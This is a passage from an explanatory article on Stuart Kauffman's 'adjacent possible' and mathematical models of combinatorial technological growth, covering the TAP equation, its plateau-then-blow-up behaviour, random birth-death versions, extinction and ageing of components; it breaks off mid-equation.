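# The adjacent possible and mathematical models of combinatorial technological explosion

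## What is the adjacent possible?

The adjacent possible is the set of things that do not yet exist but lie one step away from things that do. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, coined the term with molecules and living things in mind. Other writers have since applied it to tools, words and ideas, and several groups have built mathematical models of it. Some of these models produce a long period of slow growth followed by a sudden explosion, which is why the idea comes up in arguments about the Industrial Revolution and the pace of artificial intelligence.

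### Kauffman's definition

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, Kauffman (2003) illustrates the adjacent possible with a box that holds 1,000 species of organic molecule, which he calls the "actual". The molecules react with one another, and some reactions will probably produce new species. The adjacent possible is the set of all new species that a single reaction can produce. A species that takes two reactions to produce joins this set only once the intermediate molecule exists.

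Kauffman estimates that the early Earth had a few hundred kinds of organic molecule and the biosphere now has trillions, so life has been moving into its adjacent possible throughout its history. Yet almost everything that could exist has never been made, which he shows with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so there are 20^200 (about 10^260) different chains of length 200. If the roughly 10^80 particles in the known universe had done nothing since the Big Bang except meet in pairs to build such chains, trying again every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), they would have made at most about 10^193 attempts. The universe would have to repeat its history some 10^67 times to make them all. Physicists call a system ergodic if, given time, it passes through all the states open to it. Kauffman argues that the universe is nowhere near ergodic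 above the level of atoms, so the path that history happened to take determines what can come next.

The protein example also shows that the definition is loose. Kauffman remarks that chemists can now make any single one of those proteins. If so, all 10^260 of them are one step away from a modern laboratory, though nobody will ever make more than a vanishing fraction. An adjacent possible can therefore be immense while progress into it stays slow. Its size also depends on what counts as a step. In the box of molecules, one reaction is a natural unit, but whoever builds a model of technologies has to decide what a step is.

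### From a notebook to a bestseller's vocabulary

Kauffman started a notebook called "Investigations" in December 1994 and released a tidied version as a Santa Fe preprint, *Investigations* (Kauffman, 1996). *Classicity from Entangled Ensemble States of Knotted Spin Networks. A Conceptual Approach*, a physics paper from 2000, describes the preprint as an account of systems flowing from actual states into "adjacent possible" ones. Devereaux, in *Creative Evolution in Economics*, dates the first description of the adjacent possible to 1993, which may refer to the idea more than to the phrase. By March 1997, Kauffman and Smolin had applied the idea of looking one step ahead to physics in *A possible solution to the problem of time in quantum cosmology*. They proposed that a theory of the universe could work out the finite number of states that might follow any given state, without starting from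 a complete list of possible states.

The notebook became the book *Investigations* in 2000. In its first chapter, which the website KurzweilAI reprinted in 2001 as *Prolegomenon to a General Biology*, Kauffman describes living things as constantly pushing into novelty and promises to formalise that push as the adjacent possible. He had already extended the idea beyond chemistry in *Autonomous Agents*, a report to NASA from shortly before the book. There he writes of a chemical, a morphological and a behavioural adjacent possible, so that a new body shape or habit could be one step away, just as a new molecule could.

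Most people who know the phrase met it through the American writer Steven Johnson, who made it the title of the first chapter after the introduction in *Where good ideas come from* (2010). His newspaper essay on the same theme, *The Genius of the Tinkerer*, describes the early Earth's few ingredients: ammonia, methane, water, carbon dioxide, a few amino acids and other simple compounds. *The Adjacent Possible* (2010), an extract in The Wall Street Journal, defines the adjacent possible as the set of all "first-order combinations" of such ingredients. Sunflowers, mosquitoes and brains lay outside it because no single reaction in the primordial soup could have produced them.

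Johnson also stressed that the boundary moves outward as one explores, and mathematicians took up this idea. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) extends the definition to ideas, words, genomes and technological artefacts that someone could reach by modifying or recombining what exists. It describes a walker on a network of points. Whenever the walker reaches a point for the first time, a new part of the network appears that nobody could have seen from the earlier position.

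### A toy example with three parts

If a world has three parts, A, B and C, and one step means joining two or more of them, then four combinations are one step away: three pairs (AB, AC and BC) and one triple (ABC).

Now suppose that somebody joins A and B into a new item, D, that works. The world now holds four items, and D can enter into seven new combinations: AD, BD, CD, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Three of the original four combinations (AC, BC and ABC) are still open, so the number of open combinations has risen from four to ten.

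A set of n items has 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more. This is the total number of groups, 2^n, minus the n single items and the empty group. Each new item therefore slightly more than doubles the number of combinations. The table gives the counts for a few values of n, and these counts include combinations that people have already made.

| Existing items | Pairs only | All combinations of two or more |
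|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

The arithmetic overcounts in several ways. It counts CD and ABC separately, though they contain the same three parts and differ only in the order of assembly. It counts ABD, even though D already contains an A and a B. Above all, it includes combinations that don't work. Most combinations of real objects are useless, such as a teapot joined to a ladder, and the adjacent possible in the strict sense includes only those that work. But if a fixed share of combinations works, the number of useful ones grows as fast as the total. The TAP equation, short for "theory of the adjacent possible", uses this idea to model growth by adding new items in proportion to the number of combinations of existing ones. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) use it in *Biocosmology* to model how the range of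 possible living systems expands.

Kauffman applies much the same idea to human history. Kauffman (2013), *Enablement and adaptation*, suggests that inventing something is easier today than it was 50,000 years ago because there is more to invent with. He presents this as a conjecture and gives no measurements.

### Enabling is weaker than causing

In the toy world, A and B made D possible, but somebody still had to combine them, and might have done so a thousand years later or never. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) likewise say that existing technology in general enables what may come next but does not necessarily cause it.

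An enabling condition is something an invention cannot do without, while a cause, in the sense used here, would be enough to make the invention happen. For example, by 1900 inventors had flown gliders, and engineers had built petrol engines that were becoming light enough for flight. Nobody could have built a powered aeroplane without a wing that could carry a person and an engine to drive it, but the gliders and engines were not enough. Orville and Wilbur Wright still had to work out how to steer in the air, design propellers and pay for years of trials before their flight of 1903.

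Kauffman tells engineers that their artefacts also enable uses they never thought of, both good and bad. His example of a bad one is flying an airliner into a building. He doubts that anyone could list the adjacent possible of a biosphere or an economy in advance.

Even specialists do not always keep to the one-step rule. Steel and colleagues write that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when the American engineer Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. Under the strict definition, the Shuttle was possible but many steps away, because it depended on decades of other inventions, including digital computers, each of which had to exist before the next could. The difference matters for any model that counts possibilities, because far fewer things lie one step away than could ever follow.

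### Invention as combination before Kauffman

The idea that technology grows by combination is older than the phrase "adjacent possible". The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that inventions build on the existing stock of culture, so a larger stock yields more of them. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter had already defined economic development as carrying out "new combinations" of materials and productive forces, by which he meant new markets and forms of organisation as well as new goods. W. Brian Arthur, an economist and a colleague of Kauffman's at Santa Fe, gave the idea its fullest modern statement in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), arguing that technologies consist of parts that are themselves technologies, and that today's devices become the components of tomorrow's. Arthur also often pointed out that new things displace old ones. In the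 chapter that KurzweilAI reprinted, Kauffman repeats Arthur's example of the car, which put the buggy, the saddlery and the smithy out of business and opened the way for motels, fast-food restaurants and suburbs. Kauffman added the limit of a single step from what already exists, which gives modellers something definite to count.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Three patterns of growth in the number of items recur in the literature. Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount every year. It is exponential when the yearly gain is proportional to the quantity, as with money at compound interest. In the simplest case of hyperbolic growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the square of the quantity. The three patterns differ in their doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large. In the table, each starts at 1 and first doubles after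 ten years.

| Growth | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| Exponential | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Hyperbolic | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The doubling times in the hyperbolic row, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, form an endless series that adds up to 20 years. The stock therefore doubles infinitely many times within 20 years, and the formula reaches infinity in year 20. Mathematicians call this a blow-up. No real stock of tools or molecules can become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world by that date.

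An exponential curve also grows without limit, but its value is finite at every finite date. Steel and colleagues therefore distinguish exploding from merely tending to infinity. For a curve to explode, its doubling times must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If successive doublings took 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but the curve would never explode because the sum of those times has no upper limit.

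### The hockey stick and the scale of the axes

A "hockey-stick" curve stays nearly flat for a long time, then turns sharply upward. Steel and colleagues use the term to describe both their model's behaviour and the history of human tools.

The shape alone is weak evidence of the kind of growth, because it depends on how the chart is drawn. If a quantity doubles twenty times at a steady pace and is plotted on linear axes, the last doubling fills the upper half of the chart, and the first thirteen lie in the bottom one per cent, where they look flat. Growth seems to take off near the end, even though its rate never changed. If the chart ended after ten doublings, a similar bend would appear near the new end, at a date that looked flat on the longer chart.

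A logarithmic vertical axis removes the illusion because every doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, linear growth flattens out, and hyperbolic growth still bends upward. An upward bend on this axis shows that the doubling time is shrinking.

Steel and colleagues estimate that there were perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons, 50,000 to 15,000 years ago. They suggest thousands of tools in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and billions today. Taking these figures as 12, 300, 3,000 and 3 billion, and dating the second to 15,000 years ago, gives rough doubling times of more than 500,000 years, then about 3,000 years, then about 250.

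These figures are guesses, and the category being counted widens from stone tools to everything up to the International Space Station. Still, it is hard to attribute the most recent speed-up to these problems, because the world today would need to have fewer than 10,000 kinds of tool for the doubling time to have stayed at 3,000 years since Mesopotamia. On these figures, growth has been faster than exponential, but three intervals are too few to tell whether the doubling times shrink fast enough for a blow-up.

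## How does counting combinations lead to a plateau and then a blow-up?

The TAP equation turns the arithmetic of the toy example into a rule for growth from one time step to the next. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, proposed an early form of it as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, studied its mathematics and write it as

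M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i), where i runs from 2 to M(t).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M(t) is the item count, the number of distinct types of things at step t.
- μ (mu) is the extinction rate, the share of existing items that disappears in each step, so (1 − μ) · M(t) items survive.
- i is the size of a combination: 2 for a pair, 3 for a triple and so on.
- C(M, i), read as "M choose i", is the number of different groups of i items that one can pick from M. For example, C(4, 2) = 6, because four items form six pairs.
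- αᵢ (alpha) is the success rate for combinations of size i, the chance that a given group of i items yields a new item in one step.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every size, from pairs up to the single group that contains everything.

Koppl and colleagues start the sum at i = 1, because people also improve single goods without combining them, as they did with stone hand axes. In practice they stop it at i = 4. Cortês and colleagues start at i = 2 so that existing items do not count as new ones.

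In the model, the success rates never change and the number of inventors does not appear in the equation, so any acceleration has to come from the growing number of combinations. Koppl and colleagues intended this because they wanted to show that a takeoff needs no special cause.

### The first steps by hand

In the simplest case, every success rate is 1 and the extinction rate is 0, so every combination works and nothing disappears. Suppose the world starts with two items, A and B.

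In the first step, two starting items, A and B, form one pair, AB, which brings the count to 3. Three items have three pairs and one triple, so the second step adds four items and brings the count to 7. Seven items have 120 combinations of two or more, which makes 127 after the third step. The fourth step brings the count to 2^127 − 1, or about 1.7 × 10^38. After the fifth, the count has about 5 × 10^37 digits.

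Part of this growth comes from double counting. The four combinations in the second step include A with B, although AB already exists. Cortês and colleagues ran a version that leaves out such repeats. The sequence became 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17, so the correction delays the explosion by less than one step.

### Where the plateau comes from

If combinations of every size have the same success rate α, the sum is simply α times the 2^M − M − 1 combinations counted in the first section, and the equation becomes

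M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + α · (2^M(t) − M(t) − 1).

When α is below 1, the count takes fractional values such as 2.01. These have no meaning as numbers of tools, but the formula still works as a smooth curve through the whole numbers.

With α = 0.01 and two items, there is only one combination, and each step adds a hundredth of an item. With 20 items, there are about a million combinations, and a step adds about 10,000 items. A single step first adds more items than already exist when the count reaches 10 if α is 0.01, or 18 if α is 0.0001. Before that point the count hardly grows, and within a few steps of it the count is astronomically large.

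### Why each new item at least halves the wait

Cortês and colleagues estimate the length of the plateau from the time it takes to add one item. At the start there are 2^M₀ − M₀ − 1 combinations, where M₀ is the initial item count, and each succeeds at rate α. The first new item therefore takes about

w = 1 / (α · (2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)) steps.

Now suppose that a new item, N, has arrived. Inventors can try every old combination either with N or without it, which doubles the number of combinations. N can also form a pair with each of the M old items. In symbols,

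2^(M+1) − (M + 1) − 1 = 2 · (2^M − M − 1) + M.

The number of combinations has more than doubled, so the next item takes less than half as long as the last one, and the item after that takes less than half as long again. The total wait for infinitely many items is then at most w + w/2 + w/4 + …, which adds up to 2w. This gives an estimate of the blow-up time:

T ≈ 2 / (α · (2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)).

For two starting items the bracket equals 1, and the estimate is simply 2/α.

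The estimate is crude but can be corrected. Going from two items to three raises the number of combinations from 1 to 4, a factor of four instead of two. The smooth curve also speeds up during each wait, before the next whole item is complete. Letting the count rise continuously accounts for both effects. The time to blow-up is then (1/α) · ∫ dM / (2^M − M − 1), with M running from M₀ to infinity. For two starting items, the integral is about 0.78.

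The table compares both calculations with the simulations of Cortês and colleagues, who ran the equation without extinction until the count passed 10^10.

| Starting items | Success rate | Halving estimate (2w) | Continuous integral | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 7,800 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 20 | 14 | 20 |

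The simulated figures appear to count the starting point as a step, because the sequence 2, 3, 7, 127, 10^38 passes 10^10 at its fourth step, not its fifth. For long plateaus, the halving estimate is more than double the simulated figure, while the integral is nearly exact. For short plateaus, both are too low because even the fastest explosion takes a few whole steps. The figures in the last row agree only because two errors happen to cancel. The halving estimate still gets the main relationship right, which is that a success rate a hundred times lower makes the plateau about a hundred times longer.

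The integral also shows that a world starting with two items spends two thirds of the time before the blow-up getting to three. At a success rate of 0.0001, the third item takes about 5,100 steps to appear, and the count then grows to infinity in the remaining 2,700.

### Lower success rates for larger combinations

A constant success rate works badly for any world that starts with more than a handful of items. A hundred items have about 10^30 combinations, so a plateau of 1,000 steps would require a success rate of about 10^−33 under the halving estimate.

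It is more plausible that large combinations succeed less often than small ones. Cortês and colleagues let the success rate fall by a factor a with each additional part, so that αᵢ = α / a^(i−1). If a is 100, a given triple succeeds a hundred times less often than a given pair. While the number of items is well below a, pairs produce nearly all the new items. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of items, so the plateau follows the simplest form of hyperbolic growth from the first section. Larger combinations become the main source of new items only near the blow-up.

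For this case Cortês and colleagues estimate the blow-up time as a / (α · (M₀ − 1)). With two starting items, α = 1 and a = 1,000, the estimate is 1,000 steps, but their simulation took 1,392. With 100 starting items and a = 10,000, the estimate is about 100 steps, but the simulation took 206. Counting only pairs in continuous time gives a better formula, (2a/α) · ln(M₀ / (M₀ − 1)), which yields 1,386 and 201 steps for the same two cases.

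In the second of these runs, a world of a hundred items stays on a plateau for about 200 steps even though α is 1, so a plateau does not require a success rate of 10^−33.

### Solving the continuous version

In the continuous form of the equation, time flows smoothly and growth has a speed at every moment. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, solve it for a constant success rate and no extinction. They include changes to single items, so the number of groups is 2^M − 1, which they round to 2^M. If one measures time in steps, the speed of growth is

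dM/dt = α · 2^M.

Moving everything that contains M to one side gives 2^(−M) dM = α dt. Integrating both sides from the starting time t₀, when the count is M₀, gives

(2^(−M₀) − 2^(−M)) / ln 2 = α · (t − t₀).

Solving for M then gives

M(t) = log₂ [ 1 / (2^(−M₀) − α · ln 2 · (t − t₀)) ].

The expression in the round brackets starts at 2^(−M₀) and shrinks steadily. When it reaches zero, the fraction becomes infinite and so does its logarithm. The singularity therefore lies at

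t* = t₀ + 2^(−M₀) / (α · ln 2).

For ten starting items and a success rate of 0.0001, this is 14 steps after the start, which matches the integral in the table. For two starting items and a rate of 0.01, it is 36 steps, while the table gives 78. The last two figures differ because the table leaves out changes to single items, which matter a lot when there are only two or three items, and because rounding also matters most then.

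The solution, written in terms of the time left, is M(t) = log₂ [1 / (α · ln 2 · (t* − t))]. Each time the remaining time halves, the count rises by exactly one, whereas it doubles in the simple hyperbolic growth of the first section. The curve that uses all combinations therefore stays low until almost the last moment. At a success rate of 0.01, the count is still only about seven items one time step before it becomes infinite.

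Bellina and colleagues point out that in this solution the speed of growth follows a hyperbola, dM/dt = 1 / (ln 2 · (t* − t)), but the count does not. This distinction affects the statement in *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) that the TAP process "has a pole". A pole is a point near which a function grows like one over the distance to it, or like a power of that. When all combinations have the same success rate, the speed has a pole but the count has only a logarithmic singularity. The count itself has a pole when only pairs can combine.

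### A version with chance in it

Steel and colleagues objected to the equation of Koppl and colleagues because it produces fractional items and leaves no room for chance or for loss. Their random version keeps the item count a whole number and changes it by one at a time. It has two rules:

- Births: in a very short time δ, each group of i existing items gives rise to a new item with probability αᵢ · δ. The groups act independently, and single items count as groups of one.
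- Deaths: in the same time, each existing item disappears with probability μ · δ.

With n items present, births occur at the rate λₙ = α₁ · C(n, 1) + α₂ · C(n, 2) + … + αₙ · C(n, n), and deaths at the rate μn.

Suppose first that items never disappear. The wait between having n items and having n + 1 is then random, with an average of 1/λₙ. The time to explosion, T, is the sum of infinitely many waits, one for each n from M₀ upwards, so its expected value is the sum of 1/λₙ. Because the waits are independent, the variance of T is the sum of their variances, 1/λₙ².

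Steel and colleagues work through a case in which the success rate falls geometrically, αᵢ = α^i, so the binomial theorem reduces the birth rate to λₙ = (1 + α)^n − 1. They start with 10 items and set α to 0.01. The first birth rate is 1.01^10 − 1, or about 0.105, so the first wait averages 9.6 time units. The second averages 8.6, and the infinite series of average waits adds up to 241.73 time units.

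They report a standard deviation of 12.26, which does not follow from their formula. The first two waits alone have a combined standard deviation of 12.9, and the full sum gives about 27.8. Their ten simulated runs had a standard deviation of 11.17, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, although ten runs are few. The runs averaged about 250, close to the calculated 241.73. The average was slightly higher partly because the simulation ignored combinations of more than four items and so grew a little more slowly.

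The count grows even during the plateau in this example. With ten items, 96 per cent of new items come from changes to single items, which alone would produce exponential growth of 1 per cent per time unit. On average, the count takes 195 time units to grow from 10 to 100, then becomes infinite within the next 47. On linear axes the first phase looks like stagnation, for the reasons given in the first section's discussion of hockey sticks.

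### When the waits add up to a finite time

If only single items could give rise to new ones, the birth rate would be α₁ · n, and the average waits would shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., like the doubling times in the first section's example of growth that never explodes. Once pairs can combine as well, the waits shrink roughly as 1/n² and their sum is finite. With pairs alone, a success rate of 1 and two starting items, the sum is exactly 2. Steel and colleagues note that the same sum appears in population genetics as the expected time, in suitable units, back to the common ancestor of a very large sample of gene copies.

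In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint on random models of self-improving software, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a general rule for processes that gain items one at a time, after random waits, and never lose any. Such a process is certain to explode if its average waits have a finite sum and certain not to if they don't. As long as the birth rate moves in only one direction as the stock grows, the matching continuous equation blows up in exactly the same cases, so chance affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does.

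Chance affects the date of the explosion considerably. Li and colleagues show that if the birth rate rises by a constant factor with each new item, the uncertainty in the remaining time stays a fixed fraction of its average, however close the explosion is. The TAP equation with a constant success rate is close to this case, since its birth rate roughly doubles with each item. The standard deviation of the remaining time is then about 58 per cent of its average, even for an observer who knows the success rate exactly.

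### Explosion or extinction

With a positive extinction rate, the number of items can fall as well as rise, so the waiting times alone no longer determine the outcome. Steel and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the process either explodes or loses all its items, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite.

The proof divides the item counts into low and high. From any low count, there is some chance that every item disappears within the next time unit before a new one arrives. From any high count, births outnumber deaths so heavily that there is some chance of an explosion within the next time unit. The process therefore has at least a fixed chance, p, of ending in each time unit, whatever the count. The probability that it is still going after n time units is at most about (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

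To illustrate the theorem, they repeated their simulation of ten starting items with an extinction rate of 0.01. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. Below about 100 items, a run could either explode or die out, and above that it quickly exploded.

Koppl and colleagues wrote that even a very low success rate produces a takeoff "with probability one". The theorem confirms this only if goods never disappear. Their equation describes only the net increase in goods, but if goods can vanish at random, a small economy may lose them all before it takes off.

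In the random version, the explosion can come arbitrarily early, though with a tiny probability. At any time after the start, there is some chance that the count is already infinite, so the expected count is infinite even while nearly every run still has ten or eleven items. A typical run is therefore a better description of this process than the average.

### Why the step-by-step equation never reaches infinity

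The original equation moves in whole time steps and can never blow up in the strict sense. If the number of items is finite at one step, they have a finite number of combinations, so the next count is finite too. The count is therefore defined at every later step, whereas the continuous solution does not exist beyond t*.

The halving argument, which seemed to prove the opposite, breaks down in the step-by-step equation once the doubling time falls below one step. It fits infinitely many items into a time of 2w by assuming that each new item can be combined with others at once. In the equation, an item that appears during a step cannot be combined until the next step. This delay makes little difference while new items are many steps apart, but once doubling takes less than a step, the stock cannot feed back into its own growth as often as the argument requires.

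From then on, each step puts the old count into the exponent, M(t+1) ≈ α · 2^M(t). With a success rate of α = 0.01, the count grows from 10 to about 20, then to about 11,500, and then to a number with more than 3,000 digits. Mathematicians call this repeated exponentiation tetration.

Only discrete time steps prevent the explosion. The random version also counts items in whole numbers, but it still explodes because the wait between new items can be arbitrarily short, so infinitely many can appear in a finite period.

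Cortês and colleagues regard the finite values as an artefact of cutting time into steps. Bellina and colleagues argue the reverse, that the singularity is an artefact of the continuous approximation, because real systems are discrete and finite. Which view is right for a given system depends on whether the time step represents something real. For tools it plausibly does, since people need time to build a new device, test it and pass it on before others can use it as a part. Li and colleagues find that in their own feedback model any fixed delay of this kind, however short, prevents a blow-up. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the number of digits in the count grows exponentially. The count stays finite at every date, but it still soon exceeds anything that could physically exist.

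## Which assumptions does the blow-up depend on?

The TAP equation rests on several assumptions besides the delay before new items can serve as parts. Changing them one at a time shows that some matter a great deal to the blow-up and others hardly at all. In runs that move in whole steps, "blow-up" again means a count of more than 10^10.

### One part, two parts or four

If new items can only come from changing one existing item at a time, the number of new items per step is proportional to the number of existing items, M. In continuous form, dM/dt = c · M, where c is the rate at which one item gives rise to another. The solution is exponential growth, M(t) = M₀ · e^(ct).

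Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, take pairs as their basic case. M items form about M²/2 pairs, so with the half absorbed into the constant,

dM/dt = c · M².

Dividing by M² and integrating from the start to time t gives

1/M₀ − 1/M = c · t, and therefore M(t) = 1 / (1/M₀ − c · t).

The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(c · M₀), when the count becomes infinite. Doubling the number of starting items halves the wait.

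Solé and colleagues also cover the range between these two cases with the equation dM/dt = c · M^(1+z). Growth is exponential when z is 0 and follows the pair formula when z is 1. Any positive z produces a blow-up, at t* = 1/(z · c · M₀^z). If z is 0.1, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. When the first doubling takes ten years, the count becomes infinite after about 149 years, compared with 20 years for pairs. A blow-up therefore requires only slightly more feedback than exponential growth, and the two would be hard to distinguish in a record covering a few doublings.

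The blow-up does not depend on larger combinations. Steel and colleagues prove that, without extinction, the process explodes as long as combinations of some size (two or more items) can succeed and the world starts with enough items to form one. If only triples worked, for example, a world of two items would never change. Steel and colleagues and Koppl and colleagues both limit combinations to four parts in their calculations, which mainly changes the final phase. In the continuous model, the count still reaches infinity. In the step-by-step equation, each step raises the count to roughly its fourth power, so the number of digits roughly quadruples. Without the limit, the next count grows exponentially with the current one.

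### Extinction

Cortês and colleagues find the critical extinction rate by setting losses equal to gains at the start. With equal success rates for all sizes, M₀ items lose μ · M₀ per step and gain α · (2^M₀ − M₀ − 1), so the two balance at

μ_critical = α · (2^M₀ − M₀ − 1) / M₀.

For two items and a success rate of 0.01, the threshold extinction rate is 0.005. Simulations of this case show that a higher extinction rate makes the number of items fall to zero, while a lower one only delays the blow-up.

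| Extinction rate | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

At four fifths of the critical rate, extinction only doubles the time before the blow-up. From 0.004 down to 0.004999, each row of the table is ten times closer to the critical rate than the row before, yet adds only 160 to 180 steps. This is because the balance between gains and losses is unstable. A small surplus of gains enlarges the stock, which raises gains more than losses. Near the balance, the surplus grows by about 1.3 per cent per step, or tenfold in about 180 steps. To delay the blow-up for 10,000 steps, the extinction rate would have to match the critical rate to more than fifty decimal places.

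The critical rate also rises quickly with the starting stock. For three items it is 0.013, so a stock of three still explodes at an extinction rate of 0.01, which wipes out a stock of two. For ten items it is above 1, which would mean losing more than everything in each step, so no possible extinction rate can prevent the explosion. Cortês and colleagues conclude that the extinction rate is not a very crucial parameter.

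Chance makes extinction more likely, but even a modest initial stock of items keeps the risk low. Steel and colleagues show that in their geometric version the probability of dying out is at most (μ/α)^M₀ when μ is below α. If μ is half of α, a process that starts with ten items dies out less than once in a thousand runs. Their theorem that the process must either explode or die out also holds when the extinction rate changes over time, as long as the rate stays below some fixed limit. A permanent rise in the rate within that limit, for instance after a catastrophe, makes extinction more likely, but explosion and extinction remain the only possible outcomes.

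### An exponential phase with almost no warning

Some things change far more often by themselves than by combining. Dogs, in an example from Cortês and colleagues, evolve through mutation and through breeding with other dogs, and their genomes do not merge with that of a coffee bean they happen to chew. The two-scale TAP equation therefore gives changes to single items their own success rate, α₁, and makes the success rate for combinations, α, much smaller:

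M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + α₁ · M(t) + α · (2^M(t) − M(t) − 1).

Only the difference between α₁ and μ matters, because both multiply M(t). If α₁ is larger, exponential growth replaces the plateau. Cortês and colleagues set the difference to 0.01 and α to one in a million. The count grows by 1 per cent per step until it reaches about 17, then blows up around step 210.

Before that, growth is almost indistinguishable from a steady exponential. When there are ten items, about fifty steps before the blow-up, combinations have raised the growth rate only from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent per step. At 14 items, with some twenty steps to go, the rate is about 1.1 per cent. No real record of tools or patents is precise enough to show such a change. A long history of steady exponential growth therefore fits this model and a model with no blow-up equally well.

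### Combinations that produce something old

The TAP equation counts repeats as new items, which makes little difference when every combination succeeds. Cortês and colleagues found no simple way to exclude repeats when fewer combinations succeed, because that would require tracking which items already exist.

Villani and Serra (2023), in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, keep a record of which items have already appeared. Their items are strings of the letters A and B, such as ABB, and the simulation starts with all 14 strings of up to three letters. At each event, the computer picks at random among the possible ways to join two strings end to end or cut one string in two. It counts a resulting string only if it has never appeared before.

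If every event produced something new, the count would follow an equation with one term for cutting and one for joining, dM/dt = a · M + b · M², which blows up at

t* = (1/a) · ln(1 + a / (b · M₀)).

Because of the logarithm, making joins much rarer delays the blow-up relatively little. With ten starting items and a = 0.01, lowering b by a factor of 10,000, from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, moves the blow-up from about step 240 to about step 1,150.

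After Villani and Serra fitted the two rates in this equation, it still closely matched the simulated count with the repeats left out. No single exponential curve fitted the whole run. As a further check, they plotted y = M / (a + b · M), up to a constant factor. This levels off if M grows exponentially, but in their runs it kept rising. Because y can never exceed 1/b, they are wrong to add that it has no upper limit under explosive growth. The evidence is the shape of the curve, which rose almost in a straight line.

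Repeats matter so little here because a string of L letters has only L − 1 places where a join could have made it. Among 1,000 strings of up to 20 letters, at most 19,000 of the million ordered pairs can therefore join into a string that already exists, which is less than 2 per cent. This result assumes that any two strings make a valid third one. It resolves the concern about double counting, but doesn't show how often combinations of real devices work.

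Villani and Serra then changed the rules in two ways. In the first version, strings that reactions had produced many times took part in further reactions more often. The same number of reactions then produced fewer new types, but growth was still explosive. In the second, reactions used up the strings that went into them, and the simulated vessel received a steady supply of single letters from outside. The number of types rose to a limit, then fluctuated randomly around it. The explosion therefore depends on parts surviving their use, as a design does when it is copied into another design.

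### Components that go out of date

Inventors rarely build on very old technology. Solé and colleagues try two forms of ageing, in which an invention becomes a less useful component as more inventions follow it.

In the first, an invention that n others have followed has a weight of n^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster ageing. Adding up the weights of all M inventions gives a usable stock proportional to M^(1−γ), for γ below 1. If each new invention needs k parts, the growth rate is proportional to M^(k(1−γ)), and the count blows up if this exponent is greater than 1, that is, if

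k > 1 / (1 − γ).

When technologies combine in pairs, growth is explosive if γ is below one half, exponential if γ is exactly one half, and slower than exponential if γ is higher. When they combine in triples, growth is explosive as long as γ is below two thirds, so a larger supply of combinations can make up for faster ageing.

In the second form, the weight falls exponentially, as e^(−γn). The usable stock is then (1 − e^(−γM))/γ, which cannot exceed 1/γ. Once the stock nears that limit, the number of usable combinations stops rising and inventions arrive at a constant rate, whatever k is. In an example where inventions combine in pairs, Solé and colleagues set γ to two in a million, which limits the usable stock to 500,000 inventions. Starting from 5,000 inventions, the count at first follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity at time 250. Growth then becomes linear, at 200,000 inventions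 per unit of time. They call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole", since nothing in it can contribute to new ones.

Ageing can prevent a blow-up, but extinction cannot, because only ageing speeds up with invention. In the TAP equation, extinction removes a fixed share of items in each time step, so when growth is fast enough, new items arrive long before the old ones have gone. In the models of Solé and colleagues, new inventions make the old ones obsolete, as in Arthur's example of the car and the buggy. With exponential ageing, each new invention eventually removes as much usable stock as it adds. Whether ageing prevents a blow-up depends on how completely old inventions drop out of use. If they are still reused occasionally long afterwards, as in the first form with a small γ, the blow-up still happens.

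### Ceilings, resources and distance

Cortês and colleagues suggest a logistic TAP equation, in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions they can generate and test, but leave it for future work. The simplest logistic population model limits growth by subtracting a multiple of M². That would not restrain the full TAP equation, which would need a term that grows along with the number of combinations, because the number of triples grows as M³ and the number of all combinations as 2^M.

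Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, builds one in by assuming a fixed capacity. If x is the share of the capacity in use, then

dx/dt = a · x · (1 − x) · [(1 + αx)^n − 1],

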